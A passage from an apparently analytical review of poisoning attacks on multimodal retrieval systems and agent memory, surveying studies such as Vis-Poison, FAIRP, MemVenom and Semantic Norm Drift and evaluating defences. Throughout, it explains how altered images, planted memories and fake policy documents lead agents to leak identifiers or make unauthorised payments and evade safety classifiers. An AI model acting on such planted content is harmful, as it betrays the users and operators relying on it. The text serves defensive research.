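Ha and colleagues also tried attaching false captions to the original images. The system retrieved the planted pair for 43.2% of questions but gave the attacker's answer for only 4.8%. When they used a blank image instead, the system never retrieved the pair but still gave the attacker's answer for 4.8% of questions, so the false captions seem to have had no effect on the answers.

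*Hidden in the Metadata* (Edemacu and Shokri, 2026) describes MM-MEPA, an attack that changes only an image's metadata, such as its caption or tags. The attack succeeded in up to 91.6% of tests.

The two systems used text differently. Ha and colleagues' retriever ranked items by the similarity between the question and the image, so a new caption could not improve an item's position in the initial search. Edemacu and Shokri's retriever also scored the metadata, *t*:

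*S*(*q*, *I*, *t*) = *α* sim(*q*, *I*) + (1 − *α*) sim(*q*, *t*).

The weight *α* lies between 0 and 1, and when it is below 1, an attacker can raise an item's score by rewriting its text. Edemacu and Shokri also gave the retrieved captions to the answering model as evidence. Ha and colleagues also describe giving their model image-text pairs, but its accuracy did not fall when the captions were false, which suggests that it relied on the images. Altering text alone is therefore a threat when the retriever searches the text and the answering model relies on that text.

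The 91.6% success rate is unusually high for MM-MEPA. It came from tests with SigLIP, a retriever that found the right evidence for only 15.2% of questions even before the attack. With the other three retrievers, success on the same benchmark ranged from 36.6% to 53.0%. Edemacu and Shokri also counted a success whenever the model's answer appeared in the poisoned caption, so their success rates probably include some answers that the poison did not cause. In one set-up, the success rate was 50.0%, although the system retrieved the poisoned caption for only 40.4% of questions.

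### A false detail that the caption omits

Many systems write their own captions, which prevents an outsider from planting false ones. Vis-Poison still works in these systems because the false information is in the image itself. Suppose a garage edits a photograph so that a door with two dents appears to have six. The system's caption might still read "silver car with a dented door", which is true. When the approval agent later checks the number of dents, it uses the altered part of the image.

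Liang and colleagues illustrated this difference with a photograph of a rooster. A vision model's attention spread over the whole picture when they asked for a caption, but moved to the feet when they asked how many toes a rooster has.

The researchers made the poisoned images automatically, using one model to plan and check each edit and another to carry it out. With one attempt per question, they got a usable image for 4,416 of 6,046 questions. They selected 1,260 of these images for testing, divided equally among nine kinds of edit and between easy and hard questions, and added them to collections of up to 30,000 photographs. The system retrieved one image per question and passed it, without its caption, to one of six answering models.

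In the 30,000-item collections, the attack succeeded from retrieval to final answer in 40.16% to 65.40% of cases. Much of this variation came from retrieval. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the attacker's answer in 69.5% of cases when shown the poisoned image. Caption-based retrieval returned that image in 57.2% to 88.0% of cases, depending on the captioning model and the collection. Multiplying these rates gives an expected overall success rate of 39.8% to 61.2%, close to the measured 40.7% to 62.0%. The poisoned image was easier to find with captions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 than with those by the smaller Llama 4 Scout, so better captioning did not protect the system.

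The poisoned images also overrode knowledge that the models already had. Liang and colleagues first asked each question without an image, and the models answered 49.3% correctly on average. When they repeated those questions with the poisoned image, the models switched to the attacker's answer in 62.4% of cases on average, and every model did so in at least 59.6%. Colour changes worked best, succeeding in 86.9% of cases once the model saw the image, compared with 53.9% for layout changes.

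Retrieving three images instead of one helped only a little. In 180 cases where the poisoned image ranked first, the attack's average success rate fell from 70.6% to 63.1%. But the collections consisted of general photographs, so the two extra images probably contained little evidence for the right answer. The planted images probably also competed with fewer similar images than they would among thousands of photographs of hail damage. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that models rely on false images, but weaker evidence about how often a specialised system would retrieve one.

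### Accurate captions on irrelevant images

*FAIRP* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can take images unrelated to the question and change their pixels so that the retriever ranks them highly. These images push useful evidence out of the results, and the model answers wrongly because it lacks that evidence. The attack plants no false statements, and the captions the system writes for the images can remain accurate, so someone who later traces the error to the retrieved items may find only harmless pictures with correct descriptions.

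Ju and colleagues tested the attack across three retrievers and four answering models. It succeeded in an average of 77.6% of cases when they made images for one question, and 51.6% when they made images for a whole category of questions. These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong without retrieval and right with a clean collection, so they measure how often the attack removed the benefit of retrieval.

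FAIRP and Vis-Poison suit different attackers. FAIRP requires access to the internals of the retriever's image encoder and the captioning model. When Ju and colleagues tested images made for one retriever on another, the images reached the top three results in only 3% of cases. Vis-Poison needs no such access, but it can only change facts that a picture shows. Ju and colleagues found that 801 of their 1,000 questions were about other kinds of facts, such as the year a building was built.

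### Are uniform collections safer?

A hospital's chest X-rays look much more alike than photographs from the web. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that this similarity initially makes an attack harder. Many genuine images closely resemble any new X-ray, so a few planted ones are unlikely to outrank them unless the attacker knows which X-ray a doctor will submit.

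The same uniformity can also help the attacker, because medical images form distinct clusters. Yang, Zheng and colleagues assumed that the attacker had a sample of the collection. They divided the sample into 40 clusters and altered one image per cluster so that its embedding moved towards the cluster's centre. These images could match X-rays that the attacker had never seen. In one example, the share of queries that returned a planted image among the top five results rose from 0.01% to 5%.

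The researchers paired the images with reports that contained plausible errors, such as a different degree of severity, because models tended to reject or correct obvious mistakes. With less than 1% of the collection poisoned, performance fell by an average of 8.78% across the medical tasks. Performance recovered when they restored the original reports but kept the altered images, so the false text caused most of the drop. The altered images served to get the poisoned items retrieved.

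Uniformity did not make these collections safe, nor does it mean that their sources can be trusted. The attack assumes that someone can add records. A hospital that accepts records only from its own staff would keep out most outside attackers, but not a dishonest employee or someone using a compromised account. The insurer's collection of past cases is less protected because it includes photographs from claimants and garages, even though only the insurer manages it.

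### Checking text and images before retrieval

The simplest defence is for the system to write its own captions and ignore those that arrive with an image. The success rate of attacks that rely on planted text fell to 2.3% when Ju and colleagues adapted them to such a system. Vis-Poison and FAIRP still work against this defence, so the operator also needs a way to check the images.

The main checks performed as follows.

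| Attack | Text checks | Image checks | Image-text consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned-MRAG, copied image | No reported test | Image purification cut success by 4 points | No reported test |
| Poisoned-MRAG, altered pixels | No reported test | Image purification cut success by 66 points | No reported test |
| MM-PoisonRAG | Often blocked by a fact-check | 0% detected | 0% detected |
| MM-MEPA | No reported test | Nothing to find, as the image is unaltered | Clean and poisoned scores overlapped |
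| Vis-Poison | 22.8% blocked | 3.9% blocked by a forgery detector | Little to find, as the caption comes from the image |
| FAIRP | Little to find if the caption is accurate | No reported test | Little to find, as the caption comes from the image |
| Medical attack | Text clustering had little effect | Image clustering had little effect | Little effect |

Liang and colleagues used a text check that looked for attempts to manipulate the model and then compared the caption with information on the web. It blocked every case of PoisonedEye, an attack that puts instructions in the text beside an image. It did much worse against Vis-Poison because most captions left out the false detail. Fact-checking the image with specific questions might work better, but it would require guessing which detail a future user will ask about.

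Forgery detectors look for traces of editing. On the Vis-Poison images, the detector TruFor gave an average score of 0.11, far below its threshold of 0.5. Purification uses an image-generation model to rebuild each picture without small pixel changes, so it helps against altered pixels but hardly at all against a copied image with false text. It also reduced accuracy from 82% to 70% when there was no attack, and processing 335,135 images took about 23 hours on four high-end graphics processors.

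Consistency checks fail because most of these attackers keep image and text matched, which is also why the caption filter missed Shadowcast's training examples. Ha and colleagues also tested a detector that combined signs of unusual text with signs of altered pixels, and set it to wrongly flag 5% of clean items. At best it caught 10.4% of the poisoned items, but it caught only 3.2% to 4.0% of the images designed to match every question, less than the 5% that random flagging at the same rate would catch. If one item in a thousand were poisoned, only about one in 480 flagged items would be poisoned, even at 10.4% recall.

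Changing the search method can also block poison, but it can greatly reduce accuracy. When Liu, Yuan and colleagues searched by text alone, the copied-image attack's success rate fell from 100% to 40% in a small test. The same change reduced accuracy from 95% to 15% when there was no attack.

### Answering from each item separately

Another approach is to limit the influence of any poisoned items that are retrieved. The model answers the question from each retrieved item separately, and the system then combines the answers. Suppose the approval agent retrieves five past cases. Three lead it to refuse a claim and two lead it to pay, so the system refuses the claim by majority vote. A poisoned case can change the answer drawn from it, but not the answers drawn from the other cases.

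If *m* retrieved items are poisoned and *c* clean items each lead to the right answer, a majority vote over the answers from each item is provably right whenever *c* > *m*. This guarantee depends on a limit to the number of poisoned items retrieved and on having enough clean items that can each answer the question alone. It does not include an estimate of how likely an attacker is to exceed the limit.

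*PRA-RAG* (2026), a defence for text with provable robustness, combines results from small groups of retrieved texts instead of single ones. In its default test, the system retrieves eight texts, one of which is poisoned (20%, rounded down). If the system draws groups of three at random, 62.5% of the groups contain no poison. With two poisoned texts, the share would drop to 36%, and with three to 18%. A strong result in the default test therefore may not hold against an attacker who gets several poisoned texts retrieved.

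*ReliabilityRAG* (2025), designed for web search, gives more weight to documents that rank higher or have better reliability scores. Its guarantees hold with high probability. Rank would be a poor sign of reliability in a poisoned image collection, because the attacker designs the planted images to rank highly.

Both defences are for text. *DSPrompt* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) notes that such guarantees are difficult to extend to images, whose pixels an attacker can vary continuously. It also describes IRAG, a 2026 defence for images with text. IRAG checks whether images and text match and separates hazardous items from the rest, but it needs several references that cover the same question.

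The limit on poisoned items matters because the attacks above can fill every retrieved slot. In the main Poisoned-MRAG tests, the attacker planted five items for each question and the system retrieved three, so there was often no clean item to include in a vote. FAIRP used three planted images against three retrieved items. The main Vis-Poison tests retrieved only one image, so there were no others to combine it with.

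### Limiting what one source can supply

An operator could limit the number of poisoned items retrieved by capping how many may come from one source. If each garage could supply at most one of five retrieved cases, a single dishonest garage could not win the vote as long as at least two of the other cases led to the right answer.

The closest published test removed duplicate images, leaving one copy of each. This cut the success rate of the copied-image attack from 98% to 54% on one dataset and from 96% to 78% on another. It had no effect on the version with altered pixels, whose images all differed slightly. A limit per supplier rather than per image would cover those images too.

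Results from FAIRP also suggest that the number of planted items matters. In one set-up where a planted image always reached the top three results, the attack succeeded in 22.8% of cases with one planted image and 95.2% with three. A limit on how many items each person can submit would do little against Vis-Poison or MM-MEPA, which need only one item per question. It would also fail if one person could submit photographs under several names, so the operator needs reliable records of who supplied each item.

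### A retriever trained to resist altered images

DSPrompt, by Liu, Lai and colleagues, changes the retriever itself. It is based on the observation that a clean image scores highly because its content is relevant, while an image with altered pixels scores highly because the encoder is oversensitive to small changes. The method adds a few trainable vectors, called soft prompts, to each layer of the image and text encoders, which increases the retriever's parameters by less than 1%, and leaves the rest of the retriever unchanged.

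Training alternates between attack and defence. At each step, a simulated attacker creates new poisoned items that rank as highly as possible under the current retriever. Training then adjusts the soft prompts so that clean items rank above the poisoned ones. The training objective also penalises changes to the embeddings of clean items. The operator re-embeds the collection once, and searches then run as before.

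| Attack | Success without defence | Success with DSPrompt | Seen in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEye, Places365 | 81.2% | 6.7% | Yes |
| PoisonedEye, ImageNet | 62.7% | 4.4% | Yes |
| MM-PoisonRAG, one image for all questions | 87.0% | 0.6% | No |
| Poisoned-MRAG, altered pixels | 60.0% | 12.0% | No |

DSPrompt's results on unseen attacks are encouraging, but the defence can impair clean retrieval. It scored 69.5% for preserving clean retrieval on WebQA, the benchmark used in the MM-PoisonRAG test, compared with at least 92.9% on the other three datasets. DSPrompt also has no certified guarantee.

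All the attacks in this test altered pixels to create a false similarity to the question. A Vis-Poison image actually shows the subject of the question, with one detail changed. A copied image with false text also shows the subject. A retriever that ranks images by genuine relevance could therefore still return both.

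## Poisoned memory and the wrong diagnosis it invites

A retrieval collection changes when someone adds an item to it, while agent memory also changes when agents write to it as they work. Suppose a claimant sends the insurer a repair quote with the line "Northside is an approved repairer, no second inspection needed". The notes agent reads it and saves "Northside: approved, no second inspection". The claimant's statement is now the insurer's own note, and months later the approval agent may treat it as fact.

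In one test in *MemLineage* (2026), poisoned entries entered memory under the agent's own identity, and a defence that only checked digital signatures accepted them because the signatures were genuine. The delay between planting the poison and using it also hides the attack. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the planting looks like a normal write and the use looks like a normal read, so no single session contains evidence of both.

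Agents can also strengthen a false memory by acting on it. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which an agent makes a wrong decision because of a planted memory, stores that decision as a precedent and relies on it in later tasks. If the approval agent pays three Northside quotes without an inspection, the memory will hold three completed payments that seem to confirm the note.

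*MemSecBench* (2026) followed 310 attack cases through these stages, using 24 combinations of memory system, agent software and model. On average, the malicious content got through the writing stage in 84.2% of cases, and agents recalled it in 76.1%. It shaped the agent's decision in 53.7% and led to the harmful action in 50.3%. The largest drop came when the agent decided whether to rely on what it had recalled.

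### Companies that plant recommendations

Microsoft (2026) found that companies were already trying to plant content in the memories of AI assistants. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant receives this instruction as if the user had typed it.

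Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses promoting themselves, and any website owner could get free tools for making the buttons.

This is good evidence that companies attempt memory poisoning, but weaker evidence of how often it works. The researchers counted prompts in links, not altered memories, and they report that success varied between assistants and over time. In several cases they could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

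These attempts are also unusually easy to trace, because the saved note names the company that benefits and the link contains the full instruction. But Microsoft advises users to delete memories they don't recognise, which destroys evidence unless they copy the note first. It also gives security teams search queries for finding the links, but these cover at most 30 days of raw data, so an investigation that begins later might find the note without the link that produced it.

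### Planted memories with a visual trigger

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemVenom*, studied web agents that save screenshots and text from earlier tasks. The memory was a graph that linked related items, so retrieving one could also bring in its neighbours. The attacker plants a small group of linked items. One is a screenshot with a visual trigger, which makes the agent retrieve the group when it later visits a page showing the same trigger. Another describes the attacker's task. The group also includes an image with faint text and small pixel changes, designed to make the agent put the recalled memory ahead of the user's request.

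The researchers tested four vision-language models in three agent frameworks, with four kinds of harmful task, such as unauthorised payments. The agent retrieved the planted memory in more than 90% of tests in 47 of the 48 combinations. End-to-end success ranged from 22.5% to 99.2%, and GPT-5.4 produced both extremes in the same framework on different tasks. The researchers seem to have calculated the end-to-end rate by multiplying the retrieval rate by the rate at which the agent acted on the memory, because it equals that product in almost every combination.

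The attack always failed without the trigger screenshot, because the agent never retrieved the planted items, but it still succeeded in 75.2% of tests without the image that gave the memory priority. A defence that kept the planted items out of the search results would therefore be more effective than one that only looked for the hidden text.

Zhang and colleagues tested two defences that acted later, and both had limited success. In the agent SeeAct, fixed safety rules reduced the attack's success rate from 94.0% to 77.7%, and the safety classifier LlamaGuard reduced it to 75.9%. In a ReAct-style agent, the rules reduced it from 80.2% to 76.0%, and LlamaGuard reduced it to 50.7%.

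This attack requires more access than the companies in Microsoft's report needed. The attacker must insert several linked items into the memory before the agent uses it, and later get the trigger onto a page the agent visits. The evidence that the attack leaves normal performance intact is also weak. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of only 17 ordinary tasks, of which SeeAct completed two or three before any poisoning.

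### False memories from altered photographs

*Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque, 2026) assumes an attacker who can only make small pixel changes to images a user shares. The attacker cannot write text or read the memory, and does not know which models the system uses. For example, a compromised image host or a malicious component in an app could alter a photograph on its way from the user's camera to the agent.

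In one version of the attack, the agent misremembers a real event. The user has already discussed a healthy meal, and the attacker alters the photograph so that the agent's models misinterpret it. The agent later recalls the meal as high-calorie. In the other version, the agent remembers an event that never happened. The user uploads a photograph on a new topic with a neutral message, and a model writes a false caption for the altered image. The memory might then contain an allergen-free meal when the real one contained an allergen, with no earlier conversation to contradict it.

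Averaged over five memory systems, the attack succeeded in 61.6% of tests for misremembered events and 58.4% for invented ones. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the researchers defined success differently. The answer had to resemble the attacker's chosen image for misremembered events, but contain the false claim for invented ones. Both rates also varied widely between memory systems. For misremembered and invented events respectively, they were 37.2% and 81.3% on NGMemory, and 61.8% and 37.5% on Mem0. The per-system rates for invented events are all multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests only 16 questions per system.

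Correct answers fell by only about 17% when the altered photographs showed events that the user had already described, partly because the agent could answer some questions from the conversation alone.

Bouzidi and colleagues tested five defences against invented events on four of the memory systems, using GPT-4o-mini. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 35.9% of the time on average. Blurring each image before captioning it reduced this to 15.6%, and heavy JPEG compression reduced it to 18.8%. Both remove some of the fine pixel changes, but the researchers warn that newer attacks may survive these defences.

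Text-based defences did much worse. A language model that judged captions before storage had no effect, because the false captions were fluent and plausible. A filter that compared texts for similarity blocked 17 of 20 false captions, but reduced the attack's success on only one memory system, because the others could still find the altered photograph through the user's own message.

This attack is difficult to attribute even with a good log. The log would correctly show that the user uploaded the photograph, and a defence that treats users' uploads as trusted would accept it. An investigator would need the original from the user's phone to show that someone else had altered the image.

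### A planted company policy

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied a text attack in which the document looks legitimate. They call it Semantic Norm Drift because the document changes what the agents treat as company policy.

The test system had three agents that produced a regular report. A data agent retrieved governance policies, an analysis agent summarised the company's obligations, and a reporting agent wrote the final version. All three shared one document store, where the system saved their outputs after each session. The rules prohibited certain identifiers in reports, such as customer and patient numbers. The attacker uploaded a single document in the style of company policy that led the agents to include these identifiers.

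The store held 90 genuine background documents and did not record who had supplied each one. Once the planted document was in the store, the agents could not tell it from real policy by its origin, and the attacker did not have to do anything else.

Ahad and colleagues evaluated 70 planted documents, 50 about finance and 20 about health records. Ten of them never named the prohibited identifier and only described a procedure that implied including it. The researchers ran the system with and without each document on five open models, and measured how much more often the identifier appeared when the document was present. The average increase was 69 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b and between 51 and 64 points for the other four models. These averages leave out five documents, because gpt-oss-20b included the identifier just as often without them.

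The result depends heavily on the method used to detect the identifier. A simple text search found it in 19.5% of outputs, and adding a judge model, Phi-4, raised that to 87.7%. The researchers attribute the difference to many outputs that conveyed the identifier without using its exact name. Someone accused of causing a data breach could reasonably ask to see those outputs.

The effect lasted when the researchers tested the 14 strongest documents on four models over 20 sessions. The share of outputs without the identifier fell to 19.3% of its starting level by the fifth session and was the same at the twentieth. Without a planted document, that share rose slightly.

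### What the safety classifiers detected

Four safety classifiers checked the documents at upload and retrieval, and then the final combined report. Neither Granite Guardian nor AprielGuard, which was trained to recognise memory poisoning, detected anything. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the final reports. WildGuard flagged 30% of them, as well as 14.3% of the planted documents at upload. These detailed results contradict the study's abstract, which states that all four classifiers detected nothing.

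The number of checks is also inconsistent. The abstract gives 510, while the main text gives 508, with 340 in the main test and 168 in the multi-session test. A table in the appendix gives 170 for the multi-session test, which would account for the 510. The difference is too small to affect the finding about AprielGuard, but the error about the other two classifiers matters because an operator who investigated every flag would have had some warning.

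The style of the documents helped them get past the guard models. When the researchers rewrote five of them as blunt instructions without regulatory references, WildGuard blocked four, but AprielGuard and Granite Guardian each blocked only one.

### The attribution test

Ahad and colleagues then selected 64 failures that planted documents had caused and analysed them with three methods from Who&When, a benchmark for finding the agent responsible for a failure. One method attributed all 64 to model misalignment, meaning that the model itself had learned to behave wrongly. The researchers conclude that a company acting on this diagnosis would retrain its model and leave the planted documents in place.

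The paper's abstract presents this as the result of "the attribution system", but the two other methods produced different results. One attributed 32 failures to memory and 32 to the model. The other returned "memory ambiguous" for all 64, which at least gives an investigator a reason to check the memory.

It is unclear whether the method that failed 64 times could ever have answered "memory". Who&When's methods were designed to name an agent and a step, so the researchers must have adapted them to choose between memory and model. One adapted method answered "memory" 32 times, but the failing method never did. The test also included no misaligned models. A method that always answered "model" would have produced the same result as the failing one, so the test does not measure how well any of the methods can tell the two causes apart.

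The study reports a *p*-value of 5.21 × 10⁻²² for the 64 errors. This is the probability that a method with an accuracy of 53.5% would be wrong 64 times in a row:

(1 − 0.535)⁶⁴ ≈ 5.2 × 10⁻²².

But 53.5% is how often Who&When's best method named the right agent in ordinary failures. Deciding whether the memory or the model is at fault is a different task, so we can infer little from the tiny *p*-value about why the method failed.

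### Can logs distinguish poisoned memory from a misaligned model?

Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that auditing the model cannot separate the two causes. They compare a system with a planted document in its memory to one with a clean memory but a model trained to leak identifiers at the same rate. The two systems produce the same reports, and the classifiers flag neither, so an auditor who sees only the reports and verdicts cannot tell them apart.

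That much is true, but the log defined in the proof contains more. Apart from the classifiers' verdicts, session *t* has the record

*L*ᵗ = (*R*ᵢᵗ, *O*ᵢᵗ, *Ô*ᵗ) for each agent *i*.

*R* is the set of items the agent retrieved, *O* is its output, and *Ô* is the final report. In the proof, *R* includes the planted document in the poisoned system, and harmless filler text replaces that document in the system with the misaligned model. The logs therefore differ, as anyone who reads the retrieved items can see. They count as identical in the proof because the classifiers accept both texts.

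The company can also tell the two systems apart by running the model without the suspect memory. A misaligned model will still leak identifiers, but a sound one will stop. The researchers used this comparison to establish that the planted documents caused the harm.

For 59 of the 65 documents that had an effect, gpt-oss-20b cited the planted document in its reasoning as the authority for including the identifier. An investigator who could read that reasoning would probably have started with the document instead of the model. In the other six cases, a log of retrieved items could still have shown that the agents had read the planted document.

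Even so, a citation does not prove that the cited policy caused the leak. A misaligned model might cite a convenient policy to justify a leak that would have happened anyway, so the investigator would still need to remove the policy document and run the system again. The investigator also could not tell from the log that the policy was false or who had uploaded it.

It is hard to say how easily a person would have spotted the false policy. Annotators rated the automatically generated documents for plausibility and concern. The study describes a concern score of 1 as "highly concerning" and 5 as no concern, but it accepted documents with an average of 2.5 or lower, which as written means it kept the most worrying ones. The researchers may have described the scale backwards.

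Whether a log contains the retrieved items depends on the system's design. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes systems in which the agent calls a tool to read its memory from those in which the surrounding software adds memories to the prompt automatically. A tool call leaves a visible path from the stored item to the action. When memories are added automatically, an investigator who has only the tool calls can't see that path and could wrongly conclude that the model acted on its own.

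There is little field evidence that companies retrain models because of poisoned memory. Ahad and colleagues say Microsoft documented 31 organisations caught in this cycle. But those organisations planted the prompts, and Microsoft did not report that any victim had retrained a model.

### Three remedies and two older defences

Ahad and colleagues compared three remedies of their own with two older defences, FIDES and A-MemGuard. FIDES, introduced by Costa, Köpf and colleagues in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), is designed to track untrusted data while an agent runs. A-MemGuard, by Wei and colleagues, compares memories with each other.

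| Defence | When it acts | Planted documents | Genuine documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored origin labels | At upload and retrieval | 107 of 110 attacks blocked | About 0% blocked, no count given |
| Retrieval monitoring | During normal use | 18 of 18 flagged | 0 of 8 flagged |
| Counterfactual removal | After harm occurs | 21 of 25 identified | No false alarms in 14 clean cases |
| FIDES | Within a session | 0 of 101 harmful attacks blocked in a later session | About 0% blocked, no count given |
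| A-MemGuard | When the agent uses memories | 7 of 14 detected | 8 of 10 blocked |

The system labels each uploaded document as external and stores the label in the database, so it persists between sessions. When an agent retrieves a labelled document, a filter deletes instructions to include a field or identifier. This blocked 97.3% of attacks in the main comparison.

Another table in the study shows a less favourable result, with the method blocking 38 of 55 cases (69%). It stopped all 24 financial attacks, but only 1 of 16 health-record attacks on gpt-oss-20b and Mistral-7B. The researchers warn against combining the groups, but these figures contradict their statement that the method blocked at least 90% of attacks for every model. They attribute the failures to larger models inferring from medical vocabulary that a patient identifier was needed. But Mistral-7B is smaller than Llama-3.1-8B,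 on which the method blocked every health-record attack.

The label survived in all 55 cases, so the filter was the weak part. Even when the filter failed, an investigator could tell from the label that the document came from outside. The label would be more useful for attribution if it also identified who uploaded the document.

**Retrieval monitoring.** A planted policy has to influence several agents, so it tends to appear in the results of very different searches. For a document *m* and *n* types of query, the monitor calculates

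*W*(*m*) = [1 / *n*(*n* − 1)] × Σ *d*(*q*ᵢ, *q*ⱼ) × *b*ᵢⱼ.

The sum runs over all pairs of different queries, and *d* is the cosine distance between their embeddings. The value of *b*ᵢⱼ is 1 if both queries retrieve the document and 0 otherwise. The planted documents scored between 1.48 and 1.54, and the genuine ones scored zero. The formula cannot produce a score of 1.54 for three queries, because the average cosine distance between three vectors is at most 1.5. The reported scores may be sums instead of averages, which would not change the documents' ranking.

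A larger problem is that the test included only eight genuine documents. A real company-wide policy, such as a rule on anonymising reports, should be relevant to all three agents, so the monitor could flag it. The researchers also rewrote planted documents in 25 ways to evade the monitor, and no rewrite both evaded it and kept its full effect. But the researchers acknowledge that an attacker could plant several narrow documents, each aimed at one agent.

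**Counterfactual removal.** After a harmful report, the system reruns the task three times to confirm that the harm recurs. It then removes one document at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and reruns the task three times after each removal. The first document whose removal stops the harm in most runs is the suspected cause.

This identified the planted document in 21 of 25 cases. The reported rate of 87.5% excludes one case in which the harm did not recur. RAGForensics, a tool for tracing poisoned text, identified none. The reported result comes from the last of six rounds of testing, and the researchers changed the number of runs and some of the documents between rounds. Two earlier rounds each had one false alarm. The last round had none in 14 clean cases, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 19% at the 95% confidence level.

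Removing one document at a time also fails to identify the cause if two planted documents can each cause the harm alone, because the harm still occurs when either one is removed. The same problem could arise with a single planted document if the agent has saved a summary of it.

### Why FIDES and A-MemGuard missed the planted documents

FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted, and as public or confidential. When an agent combines several pieces of data, the result takes the most restrictive of their labels. If the agent's context contains untrusted data, a policy can block consequential actions, such as sending an email to an outside address. The decision depends on the labels, so persuasive wording cannot change it.

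Blocking every action after an agent reads an outside document would make the agent nearly useless, so FIDES can store untrusted text in a variable, which the main model passes to a tool without reading it. A separate model with no tools can extract limited information from the variable in a fixed format. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, FIDES stopped every attack when it had suitable policies. With GPT-4o and the policies in force, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent.

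Ahad and colleagues found that FIDES blocked 99 of 101 harmful attacks in the session where the document arrived. It failed in the later session because the document store had not saved the document's label. FIDES was designed for a single run, so the failure came from a gap in its coverage, not from its rules. If the store saved each document's label and returned it with the document, FIDES could apply the same policy in later sessions.

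A-MemGuard instead compares the reasoning that each retrieved memory leads to. A model works out separately, for each memory, what the agent should do, and the system discards memories whose reasoning differs from the rest. It stores the rejected reasoning as a "lesson" and checks future plans against it.

Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cut attack success by more than 95%, but that figure describes its best results at the retrieval stage. Against one attack on a health-records agent, success fell from 100% to at most 2.1% at the retrieval stage, but end-to-end success fell from 100% to between 6.4% and 36.2%, depending on the model and retriever. On a question-answering task, end-to-end success fell by only 5 to 19 percentage points. Against another attack, which planted memories through ordinary conversation, success fell from about 67% to 26% on one model and from 66% to 23%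 on another.

The method relies on most memories being clean, as do the voting defences for retrieved documents. When this was true, retrieving more memories helped, and in one set-up the attack's end-to-end success fell from 42.1% with two memories to 4.3% with eight. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes how an attacker can defeat the comparison by filling the memory with consistent false entries until the genuine ones look unusual.

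New company policies pose a similar problem, since a genuine change of rules also differs from past practice. In the comparison by Ahad and colleagues, A-MemGuard blocked 80% of the genuine documents but only 50% of the planted ones. A company could not use a filter that rejects most of its real policies. However, the test was small, and the researchers describe A-MemGuard as looking for openly hostile wording, whereas the original design compares reasoning. Their version may therefore have performed worse than the original would.

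### Labels that pass to summaries

A stored label is not enough if an agent can remove it by rewriting the text. Suppose the notes agent summarises an external document that contains a false claim, then saves the summary as internal. The claim is now stored without its external label. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that their labels have this weakness.

*MemLineage* addresses it by passing the external label to every entry derived from an external source. When an agent tries to take a sensitive action, the system checks the ancestors of the memories involved. In its tests, this blocked the poisoned entries that the signature check had accepted. *Flowsh* (2026) applies a similar rule to agents that work with files. It stores each file's label with the file and gives each output the combined labels of all inputs that might have influenced it.

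With this caution, almost every note in the claims system would be untrusted, because almost every note comes partly from a claimant or garage. If the approval agent could not pay on the basis of untrusted notes, it could pay almost no claims.

*PerMIT* (2026) lets a user approve specific entries. The system shows the exact text and, if the user accepts it, creates a trusted copy and leaves the untrusted original unchanged. An investigator can then see both the outside source and a record of the approval. However, this approach makes the user responsible for spotting false claims, and Costa and colleagues warn that people who are often asked for confirmation may approve requests without much thought. A user who believed the false policy was real would probably approve it.

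### Quarantining an entry and everything derived from it

Suppose the insurer discovers in July that the note about Northside is false. Deleting it immediately would destroy evidence and leave any copies in use. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends that operators quarantine a suspect entry and record its lineage before deleting anything. Agents can no longer retrieve a quarantined entry, but investigators can still read it. The insurer should also save a copy of the whole memory so it can later rerun the claim under the original conditions.

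The next step is to find the entry's descendants. The insurer could start with the known poisoned entries, *Q*₀, and repeatedly expand the set:

*Q*ₙ₊₁ = *Q*ₙ ∪ {entries written in a session after an agent retrieved an item in *Q*ₙ}.

The search ends when it finds no new entries. It can find a summary that shares no words with the original, because it follows what the agents read and wrote instead of comparing texts. It will also include unaffected entries, such as a note about another garage that an agent wrote in the same session. The insurer could quarantine the whole set, then restore entries after checking them.

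In some memory systems, the quarantine must block access through links as well as direct searches. In Memora, one of the systems in the *MemoryDojo* tests, a retrieved fact can bring in the original conversation through a link.

*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) records which agent created each memory, how it arrived, how much the system trusted that agent at the time, and every later change. This lets an operator isolate everything a given agent wrote. But in the claims system, the notes agent writes all the notes, so isolating its work would disable the whole memory. The insurer would also need to know which claimant or garage supplied the information behind each note.

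After the quarantine, the insurer can rerun the July claim on the saved copy, first without the original note and then without the note and all the entries derived from it. If the approval agent still pays in the first run but not in the second, the derived entries were enough to cause the payment. The insurer also has to review other payments that relied on these entries, because restoring the memory does not reverse them.

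Repair often damages harmless memories. In *MemSecBench*, agents removed the poison in 86.3% of successful attacks but preserved the harmless memories in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%. Wiping the memory would always remove the poison, so a high removal rate alone is weak evidence of a good repair.

*memorywire* (2026) uses a score that accounts for this:

recovery = harmonic mean(*E*, *U*) × *R*.

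*E* measures how much of the poison the repair removes, *U* how much useful memory it keeps, and *R* how well it prevents the poison from returning. Doing nothing scores zero because *E* is zero, and wiping all memory scores zero because *U* is zero. In a test with 30 poisoned entries, the most effective repairs used records of each entry's origin. A tool that searched for injected instructions and leaked secrets scored only 0.036, because the poisoned entries contained plausible false facts instead.

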